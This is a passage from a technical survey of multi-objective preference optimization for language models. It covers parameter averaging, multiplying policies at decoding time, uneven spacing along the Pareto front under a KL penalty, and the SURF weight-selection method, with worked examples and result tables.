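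*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* also claims that combining objectives into one score misses parts of the Pareto front. Its method maximizes one objective while setting minimum values for the others, so its optimal policy is again the reference policy tilted by a weighted sum, with the constraints' Lagrange multipliers as weights. The probability of beating another response replaces the reward in this sum.

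The supporting example has two pairs of rewards for a number y between 0 and 1. One pair is √y − y and −y², leaving out terms that depend only on the prompt. The Pareto-optimal values of y run from 0 to 1/4, and both rewards are concave in y, so each of these values maximizes the weighted sum for some weights, even without randomization. The weighted sum therefore can't be why the trained policies missed the front in this case. With the other pair, part of the front for deterministic policies curves inward, but randomizing between y = 0 and y = 1 beats the points there. The policies that fell short were trained with DPO, which includes a KL penalty, while the constrained baseline that did well was deterministic and had no penalty.

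The larger experiment fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on helpfulness, humor and harmlessness. The new method scored 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17, compared with 0.04, −0.09 and 0.08 for the weighted-sum method MODPO. But the new method regularly replaces its reference model with a recent version of the policy, so it can move further from the original model than a method with a fixed reference. This may explain part of its advantage.

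Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026) provide less direct evidence in *A Tale of Two Problems*. They choose the proportions for mixing training data and find that Chebyshev weighting gives better results on Llama-3.2-1B than two baselines with linear weights. The policy comes from training on the chosen mixture, so the claim about directly optimizing expected rewards doesn't cover it.

### One adapter for every set of weights

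Training a separate policy for every set of reward weights takes a lot of compute, so several methods interpolate instead. This might work because the tilted policy's log probabilities change linearly with the reward weights, apart from a term that is the same for every response to a prompt.

Panacea, whose theorem appeared earlier, feeds the weights into its network through a low-rank correction to each weight matrix W_0:

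W = W_0 + U Σ Vᵀ

The diagonal matrix Σ has eight trainable entries, followed by the user's weights multiplied by a trainable scale. Changing the weights therefore changes each matrix linearly, but later layers can make the resulting change in log probabilities nonlinear. Training on randomly drawn weights is meant to give useful results between the extremes, so the user can choose any weights without more training.

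Zhong and colleagues compared Panacea with rewarded soups, which averages the parameters of models trained on single rewards. The table gives the hypervolume of each method's results, where higher is better. The scales differ between rows because the experiments measure success in different units.

| Starting model and training | Objectives | Rewarded soups | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B, RLHF | 2 | 517 | 915 |
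| Llama 2 7B, RLHF | 2 | 519 | 840 |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 2 | 0.318 | 0.337 |
| Llama 2 7B, RLHF | 3 | 13,519 | 17,097 |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 10 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Panacea's advantage was large with RLHF and small with DPO. In the two-objective RLHF test on Llama 2, however, rewarded soups produced more evenly spread results by both measures of spacing. When Zhong and colleagues replaced Panacea's trainable scale with fixed values from 1 down to 0.00001, every value gave a much worse front.

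On Llama 1, Panacea also did better than 11 models trained separately for different weights, an approach researchers usually treat as the upper limit. No policy can beat the exact optimum on the weighted penalized objective, so either the separate runs fell short of their optima or Panacea gained raw reward by drifting further from the reference model. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning about one trade-off helped the shared model with others. That would be an advantage in training, and the objective is still a weighted sum.

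### Averaging parameters

Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one training run for each reward. All the runs start from the same model, and the user averages the resulting parameters:

θ_w = Σ w_i θ_i

Averaging the models' parameters gives a single network that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. If the models differ only in a final linear layer, this also averages the scores from which they compute token probabilities. In general, it doesn't average the scores, because a network's output is not linear in its parameters.

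Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use an attention layer to illustrate the problem. The product of two matrices, Q and K, determines how strongly each token draws on the others. Reversing the sign of both matrices leaves their product unchanged, so two models that differ only in this way behave identically. Averaging their parameters equally, however, makes both matrices zero, and the layer then weights all tokens equally. Fine-tuning from the same model makes such an extreme mismatch unlikely but does not rule it out. Shi and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, for some networks and rewards no average of the parameters trained on each reward separately gives the optimal policy.

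In most comparisons here, rewarded soups do worse than methods that train for intermediate weights. In Li and colleagues' tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, every soup was worse than some model trained on a weighted sum. Zhong and colleagues found that with three objectives, most averaged models clustered in one corner of the plot, so changing the weights gave users little control.

### Multiplying policies

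Multi-objective decoding, or MOD, also starts with one model per reward, but it combines their probabilities. For whole responses, this is the geometric mixing described earlier, and it is exact. If each single-reward policy π_i is the tilt for its own reward, at the same β and with the same reference model, then

Π π_i(y|x)^{w_i} = π_ref(y|x) · exp( w·r(x, y)/β ) / Π Z_i(x)^{w_i}

The reference model appears to the first power because the weights sum to one. The denominator doesn't depend on the response, so rescaling the product gives exactly π_w.

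The KL penalty makes this possible because a policy trained with it retains information about every response. Without a penalty, a policy might always give the response with the highest reward, and its probabilities would contain no information about which other responses are good compromises. Shi and colleagues prove that, for penalties such as total variation and Pearson's divergence, no method that uses only the single-reward policies and the reference model can always find a good combination.

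Rescaling over all possible responses is impractical, so MOD applies the formula to one token at a time. For a partial text h, it scores each next token a by

Π π_i(a|h)^{w_i}

Multiplying token probabilities only approximates the exact tilt. Let V_i(ha) be the value, as defined earlier, of continuing from the extended text when reward i has all the weight, and V_w(ha) the value for the weighted reward. Multiplication gives the token a factor of exp(Σ w_i V_i(ha)/β), but the exact tilt needs exp(V_w(ha)/β). V_w is never larger than Σ w_i V_i, and it can be much smaller when different continuations score high on different rewards. In effect, the product counts a different favorable continuation for each reward, although the model can write only one.

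In an invented example, the policy generates two tokens, and the first is X or Y. After X, one choice of second token earns rewards of (1, 0) and the other earns (0, 1). After Y, both choices earn (0.6, 0.6). The reference model is uniform, β is 0.1, and the two rewards have equal weights.

| Policy | Probability of X | R_1 and R_2 (each) | J_1 and J_2 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
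| Exact weighted tilt | 0.269 | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.965 | 0.504 | 0.449 |

Each single-reward policy gives X a much higher probability than Y, because it can follow X with the ending that earns 1. Multiplying the policies' probabilities keeps X likely, but the combined policy then produces the two endings equally often, averages only 0.5 after X, and does worse than the reference model. The formula is exact for the final token, where no later choices remain, and the error comes entirely from the choice between X and Y.

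Small errors in the single-reward models can also have large effects when the models are combined. In the two-token example with "00" and "11", the best independent policy for each reward at β = 0.1 is within 0.00005 nats of the exact tilt. Multiplying the exact tilts at equal weights gives "00" and "11" a probability of 0.497 each, but multiplying the independent policies gives back the reference model, where each has a probability of 0.25. Each independent policy makes its least favored response about 22,000 times too rare, which has almost no effect until one multiplies the policies. Shi and colleagues' bound on MOD's error accordingly requires accurate log probabilities for every response, including rare ones.

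In practice, MOD picks the highest-scoring token at each step instead of sampling. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding token by token can reduce quality. They also note that the method doesn't give a distribution for measuring KL divergence, so they show sample responses as evidence that the outputs stay close to the reference model's. Their plots therefore compare raw rewards without matching how far the outputs drift from the reference model.

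On summarizing Reddit posts with Llama 2 7B models, MOD generally did better than both rewarded soups and separate training on weighted sums. On the assistant task, it beat rewarded soups for every pair of rewards, but separate training balanced harmlessness and humor better. With equal weights on all three rewards, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of parameter averaging. On a safety task, MOD did slightly worse than MODPO.

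MOD keeps one model per reward in memory and runs all of them for each token, while averaging leaves only one model to run. However, the models MOD combines only have to share a tokenizer. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter general models. With weights of 0.75 on the coding model and 0.1 and 0.15 on the general models, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test and 44 on a mathematics test, compared with 41.7 and 33 for the coding model alone. These models are not tilts of one reference model, so the exact formula doesn't apply, and the gains are evidence only that the combination can work in practice.

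## Why reaching a point is easier than choosing it

The supporting hyperplane theorem guarantees that every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some choice of weights, but it doesn't give their values. Developers who want a range of compromises usually train at evenly spaced weights, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and hope for evenly spaced policies. Often, though, most of the policies bunch together near the ends of the front. People had frequently observed this before Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explained why it happens. A weight fixes the slope of the front at the chosen point, and evenly spaced points can have very unevenly spaced slopes. With a KL penalty, we can calculate the effect exactly.

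### How far a small change of weight moves the policy

Let w be the weight on the first reward and 1 − w the weight on the second. Raising w slightly makes responses with a higher r_1 − r_2 more likely. By the covariance formulas given earlier, the difference between the raw rewards grows at the rate

d(R_1 − R_2)/dw = Var(r_1 − r_2)/β

where the variance is over the current tilt's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. As shown earlier, β times the change in K equals the weighted change in raw reward. Subtracting this from each raw reward gives the rates for the penalized rewards:

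dJ_1/dw = (1 − w) · Var(r_1 − r_2)/β

dJ_2/dw = −w · Var(r_1 − r_2)/β

The ratio of the two rates is −w/(1 − w), which is the slope that Das and Dennis describe. By Pythagoras' theorem, the point on the front moves at the speed

v(w) = √((1 − w)² + w²) · Var(r_1 − r_2)/β

Jiang and colleagues derive this formula, along with a longer one for decision processes with many states. The square root varies only between 0.71 and 1, so nearly all the unevenness comes from the variance. The variance is large when the policy divides its probability between responses that favor different rewards, and close to zero when it puts nearly all its probability on one kind of response.

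In the three-response example, r_1 − r_2 is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. The table shows A's probability and the speed at two penalty strengths.

| Weight on the first reward | Probability of A, β = 0.5 | Speed, β = 0.5 | Probability of A, β = 0.05 | Speed, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.355 | 1.00 | 0.468 | 13.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.427 | 1.00 | 0.965 | 1.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.058 |
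| 1 | 0.696 | 0.86 | 1.000 | 0.0001 |

At β = 0.5, the point moves along the front at a nearly constant speed as the weight changes, so evenly spaced weights work well. At β = 0.05, it moves about 100,000 times faster in the middle of the front than at the ends. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.2/β), which is about 1.5 at β = 0.5 and about 55 at β = 0.05.

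### Why the middle is hard to hit

Suppose a developer trains a policy at each of the eleven weights 0, 0.1, …, 1 with β = 0.05. Ten of the policies have penalized rewards within 0.04 of an end of the front. The eleventh is in the middle, 0.67 away from its nearest neighbors.

As β shrinks, the front approaches the straight line between "always A" and "always B", so its slope becomes almost the same everywhere. At equal weights, the front curves like a circle of radius 0.5 when β = 0.5 and one of radius 6.6 when β = 0.05. On the flatter curve, a small change in slope corresponds to a long stretch of the front. Five evenly spaced policies, including the two ends, need weights of about 0, 0.26, 0.5, 0.74 and 1 at β = 0.5, but 0, 0.47, 0.5, 0.53 and 1 at β = 0.05.

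A smaller β also requires more precise weights. To keep A's probability within 0.05 of its value at equal weights, the weight must be accurate to about 0.07 at β = 0.5 and about 0.005 at β = 0.05. A developer can still find the right weight by trial and error, because R_1 − R_2 always rises with w unless the two rewards differ only by a constant. If R_1 − R_2 is too high after one run, the next should use a lower w. But each trial requires a training run, and noise in training may have a larger effect than a change of 0.005 in the weight.

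The problem is milder when the prompts are varied. The expected rewards at each prompt change mainly near the weight at which its best responses tie. If B earned (0, 0.5) at one prompt and (0, 2) at another, with A still earning (1, 0), A and B would tie at a weight of 1/3 at the first prompt and 2/3 at the second. With thousands of prompts, these ties may be spread over a wide range of weights, so the average rewards would change more smoothly than in the example. The policy for any one prompt could still switch abruptly.

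Bunching is not always a fault. If users value the rewards in fixed proportions, and those proportions are spread evenly across users, then at β = 0.05 a policy close to one end or the other of the Pareto front suits nearly all of them best. Evenly spaced policies are more useful to people who want to compare several compromises before choosing one, or whose goals are nonlinear.

### Equal weights on unequal scales

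A weight's effect depends on the scale of the reward it multiplies. If the second reward in the example is multiplied by three and the weights stay equal, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 changes from (0.355, 0.355, 0.290) to (0.098, 0.724, 0.178), in the order A, B, C. Raising the first weight to 0.75 makes A and B equally likely again, but the policy is then (0.365, 0.365, 0.270) because the combined reward is 1.5 times the original, which has the same effect as lowering β to 0.33. No choice of weights restores the original policy unless β also changes.

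The scale of a reward model trained on comparisons depends on how consistently people judge, because differences in score are log odds. If 73% of labelers prefer the more helpful of two responses, the scores differ by about 1. If 95% prefer the more harmless one, the scores differ by about 2.9. Equal weights would therefore give harmlessness almost three times as much influence on this pair, though the labelers never said that harmlessness mattered more.

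The ambiguity is greater when a developer tries to recover several rewards from a single set of comparisons. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* studies experts who see two alternatives and give one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. In the paper's model, the sum of the reward differences determines how likely the expert is to prefer one alternative to the other. A larger spread among those differences makes "incomparable" more likely, because it means the alternatives are good in different ways.

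Comparisons of this kind identify the sum of the rewards, but not the individual rewards. With two rewards, they leave open which reward is which and how strongly the two conflict. The expert's sensitivity to conflict could be high and the conflict mild, or the reverse, and the answers would look the same. The learner has to assume some value for the sensitivity. If c is the true sensitivity divided by the assumed one, a weight w on the first learned reward is equivalent to a weight of

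1/2 + c(w − 1/2)

on one of the true rewards. When c = 0.5, a sweep from 0 to 1 covers true weights only from 0.25 to 0.75.

If the policies were trained with a KL penalty, the speed formula implies that such a sweep would cover only about half the length of the front at β = 0.5 in the three-response example. At β = 0.05, it would cover almost all of the front, and the remaining weights would barely move the policy. The paper recommends assuming a sensitivity at least as high as the true one, so that c is at most 1. If c were 1.5, putting all the weight on one learned reward would give true weights of 1.25 and −0.25, and training would then reward the model for doing badly on the second objective.

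With three rewards, this can happen even when c = 1, because the answers also fit any rotation of the rewards that preserves their sum. Putting all the weight on one learned reward could then correspond to true weights of (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The paper proves that equal weights on the learned rewards always correspond to equal weights on the true ones, and that weights close enough to equal still give Pareto-optimal policies. For weights further away, it guarantees only that no other policy is better on all three true rewards by more than a certain margin. When c = 1, this margin can be as large as a quarter of the widest range of any reward.

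These results assume that the model of the expert is correct and that the comparisons are varied enough. Asking about each quality separately avoids the rotations but leaves the problem of scale.

### Training for one set of weights and using another

A developer may also train a model for one set of weights and later need different ones, for example when a safety policy changes. The tilt formula shows why this is a bigger problem under a weak penalty. If the reference model gives two responses the same probability, training makes the one with the lower weighted reward exp(−g/β) times as likely as the other, where g is the gap between their weighted rewards. With a weight of 0.6 on the first reward, B's weighted reward is 0.2 lower than A's, so training makes B 0.67 times as likely as A at β = 0.5, but only 0.018 times as likely at β = 0.05. If the preferred weight later falls to 0.4, B becomes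 the best response, but the model trained at β = 0.05 almost never produces it.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* proves the result mentioned earlier by comparing the trained model with an ideal system that picks the best possible response for the new weights. This comparison favors the ideal system, which incurs no penalty for drift and never has to search for a rare response. If the reference model gives the best response once in a thousand samples, a real system would need about a thousand samples on average to find it.

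Comparing two trained policies avoids this problem. As shown earlier, a policy's shortfall on a weighted objective is β times its KL divergence from the tilt for those weights. A policy trained at a weight of 0.6 and judged at 0.4 loses 0.028 at β = 0.5 and 0.189 at β = 0.05. The loss is nearly seven times larger under the weaker penalty, even though the β multiplying the divergence is ten times smaller.

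Smaller changes in the weights can alter the policy a lot while barely changing its weighted score. At β = 0.05, a policy trained at a weight of 0.6 and judged at equal weights scores only 0.031 below the best policy, because on a nearly flat front all the compromises have similar weighted scores. But its second penalized reward is −0.021, compared with 0.483 for the policy trained at equal weights, which is a large difference to a developer who cares about balance.

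*Optimal Use of Preferences* suggests a stronger penalty when the goal may change, which also limits the damage from errors in the reward model. It recommends keeping a general model and choosing among its responses later if time and computing power allow. When only a few responses can be sampled, building the preference into the model can work better.

### Spacing policies by distance along the front

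Jiang and colleagues designed SURF to choose weights that space the policies evenly. Adding up the speed from 0 to w gives the distance traveled along the front:

s(w) = ∫₀ʷ v(u) du

Dividing by the total length gives Φ(w) = s(w)/s(1), the fraction of the front covered by the time the weight reaches w. To divide the front into N equal parts, SURF uses the weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. A developer who wants more policies in one region can choose other fractions.

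For a single prompt with known rewards, we can calculate Φ before training any policy. If the rewards are estimated from T noisy samples, the error in Φ shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. We could do the same for a language model by reweighting scored samples from the reference model to estimate the variance in the speed formula. Like the earlier estimates of reward and drift, this estimate would become unreliable for policies far from the reference model.

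SURF's general version needs no formula for the speed, and instead measures distances between partly trained policies. It starts with evenly spaced weights and repeats four steps:

1. Train each policy briefly at its current weight, starting from its previous parameters.
2. Measure the straight-line distance between neighboring policies' penalized rewards, and add these up to estimate distances along the front.
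3. Fit a smooth rising curve through the results and blend it with the previous estimate of Φ, giving the new curve a share α.
4. Choose new weights from the blended curve.

For problems with two objectives, Theorem 1 in *SURF* bounds the error in Φ plus a multiple of the remaining training error. Each round multiplies the bound by at most 1 − α/4, until it reaches a floor proportional to 1/N² that comes from measuring a curve at only N + 1 points. With α = 0.3, the value used in most of the experiments, the reducible part of the bound falls by 42% after seven rounds and by 90% after thirty.

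The theorem requires enough training in each round and a large enough N. The necessary N grows at least as fast as the 1.5 power of the ratio of the highest speed to the lowest. In the three-response example, this ratio is about 1.2 at β = 0.5 but about 100,000 at β = 0.05. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the penalty is weak, which is also when evenly spaced weights work worst. SURF may still help then with only a handful of policies, but the theorem gives little assurance that it will.

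Even spacing also depends on the units of the rewards, because distance along the front combines both rewards. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, equal weights give the halfway point of the front. If the second penalized reward were plotted at ten times its value, the halfway point would move to a weight of about two thirds, although the policies would be the same. Jiang and colleagues do not rescale the objectives in their experiments.

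### What SURF achieved

The main measure of spacing is the gap ratio, the largest distance between neighboring points divided by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means perfectly even spacing. Because badly trained policies can be evenly spaced too, Jiang and colleagues also report hypervolume, the area that the points dominate. The table compares SURF with evenly spaced weights. The ± figures are standard deviations.

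| Task | β | Gap ratio, even weights | Gap ratio, SURF | Hypervolume, even weights | Hypervolume, SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 1.5 | 17.16 | 1.45 | 0.00183 | 0.00387 |
| Fishwood | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.12 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| Mountain Car | 0.05 | 74.96 ± 97.16 | 3.75 ± 3.75 | 890 ± 270 | 1,110 ± 230 |
| Summarization | 0.05 | 5.89 ± 1.15 | 2.93 ± 5.35 | 3.76 ± 0.31 | 4.03 ± 0.35 |

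In this version of Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine follows a stochastic policy with a KL penalty for departing from random movement. Evenly spaced weights produced many nearly identical policies. SURF's policies shifted gradually from short dives to valuable treasures, and it more than doubled the hypervolume. UMOD, which fits a model of the front and uses it to choose weights, came close to SURF, with a gap ratio of 2.41 and a hypervolume of 0.00385. The rewarded soups method spaced its policies most evenly, with a gap ratio of 1.04, but they were not on the front.

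In Fishwood, an agent divides its time between fishing and collecting wood. The hypervolumes are practically equal, so the only benefit is better spacing. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the objectives are to arrive quickly and to use one of its controls sparingly. SURF had the best average hypervolume and spacing, but the results varied widely over eight runs.

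For the summarization task, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct using PPO and low-rank adapters. The baseline and SURF each produced six policies, all starting from a model trained for ten epochs at equal weights. The baseline then trained each policy for twelve more epochs at a fixed weight. SURF took the baseline's policies after five of those epochs and trained the four middle ones for seven more, adjusting their weights after each epoch. It reused the baseline's two end policies, so the methods differ only in the middle of the front.

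The gap ratio halved and hypervolume rose slightly, but both results are uncertain. Each is an average over ten batches of only 64 prompts, and one unusually short gap in a batch can make that batch's ratio very large. Since a gap ratio can't be below 1, a mean of 2.93 with a standard deviation of 5.35 implies that at least one batch had a ratio above 16. If we treat the batches as independent, both improvements are less than two standard errors.

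A third measure, the coefficient of variation, gives stronger evidence. It is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, so it uses all five gaps instead of only the largest and smallest. It fell from 0.65 ± 0.12 to 0.30 ± 0.17, a difference of about five standard errors. SURF probably spaced these particular policies more evenly. However, the standard errors reflect only variation between evaluation batches, so they don't measure how much the result would change if the models were trained again. The evaluation prompts also came from the training split of the dataset.

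SURF can also choose weights for other scalarizations. On two artificial fronts with dents, linear weights reached only the two endpoints, while evenly spaced Tchebycheff weights reached 16 distinct points with gap ratios of 1.66 and 1.86. Choosing the Tchebycheff weights with SURF reduced both ratios to 1.00.

With three or more rewards, the front is a surface or a higher-dimensional shape, so distance along a curve no longer describes it. Jiang and colleagues show how to replace speed along the curve with the area of the front that a small patch of weights covers, but they leave an efficient algorithm for future work.
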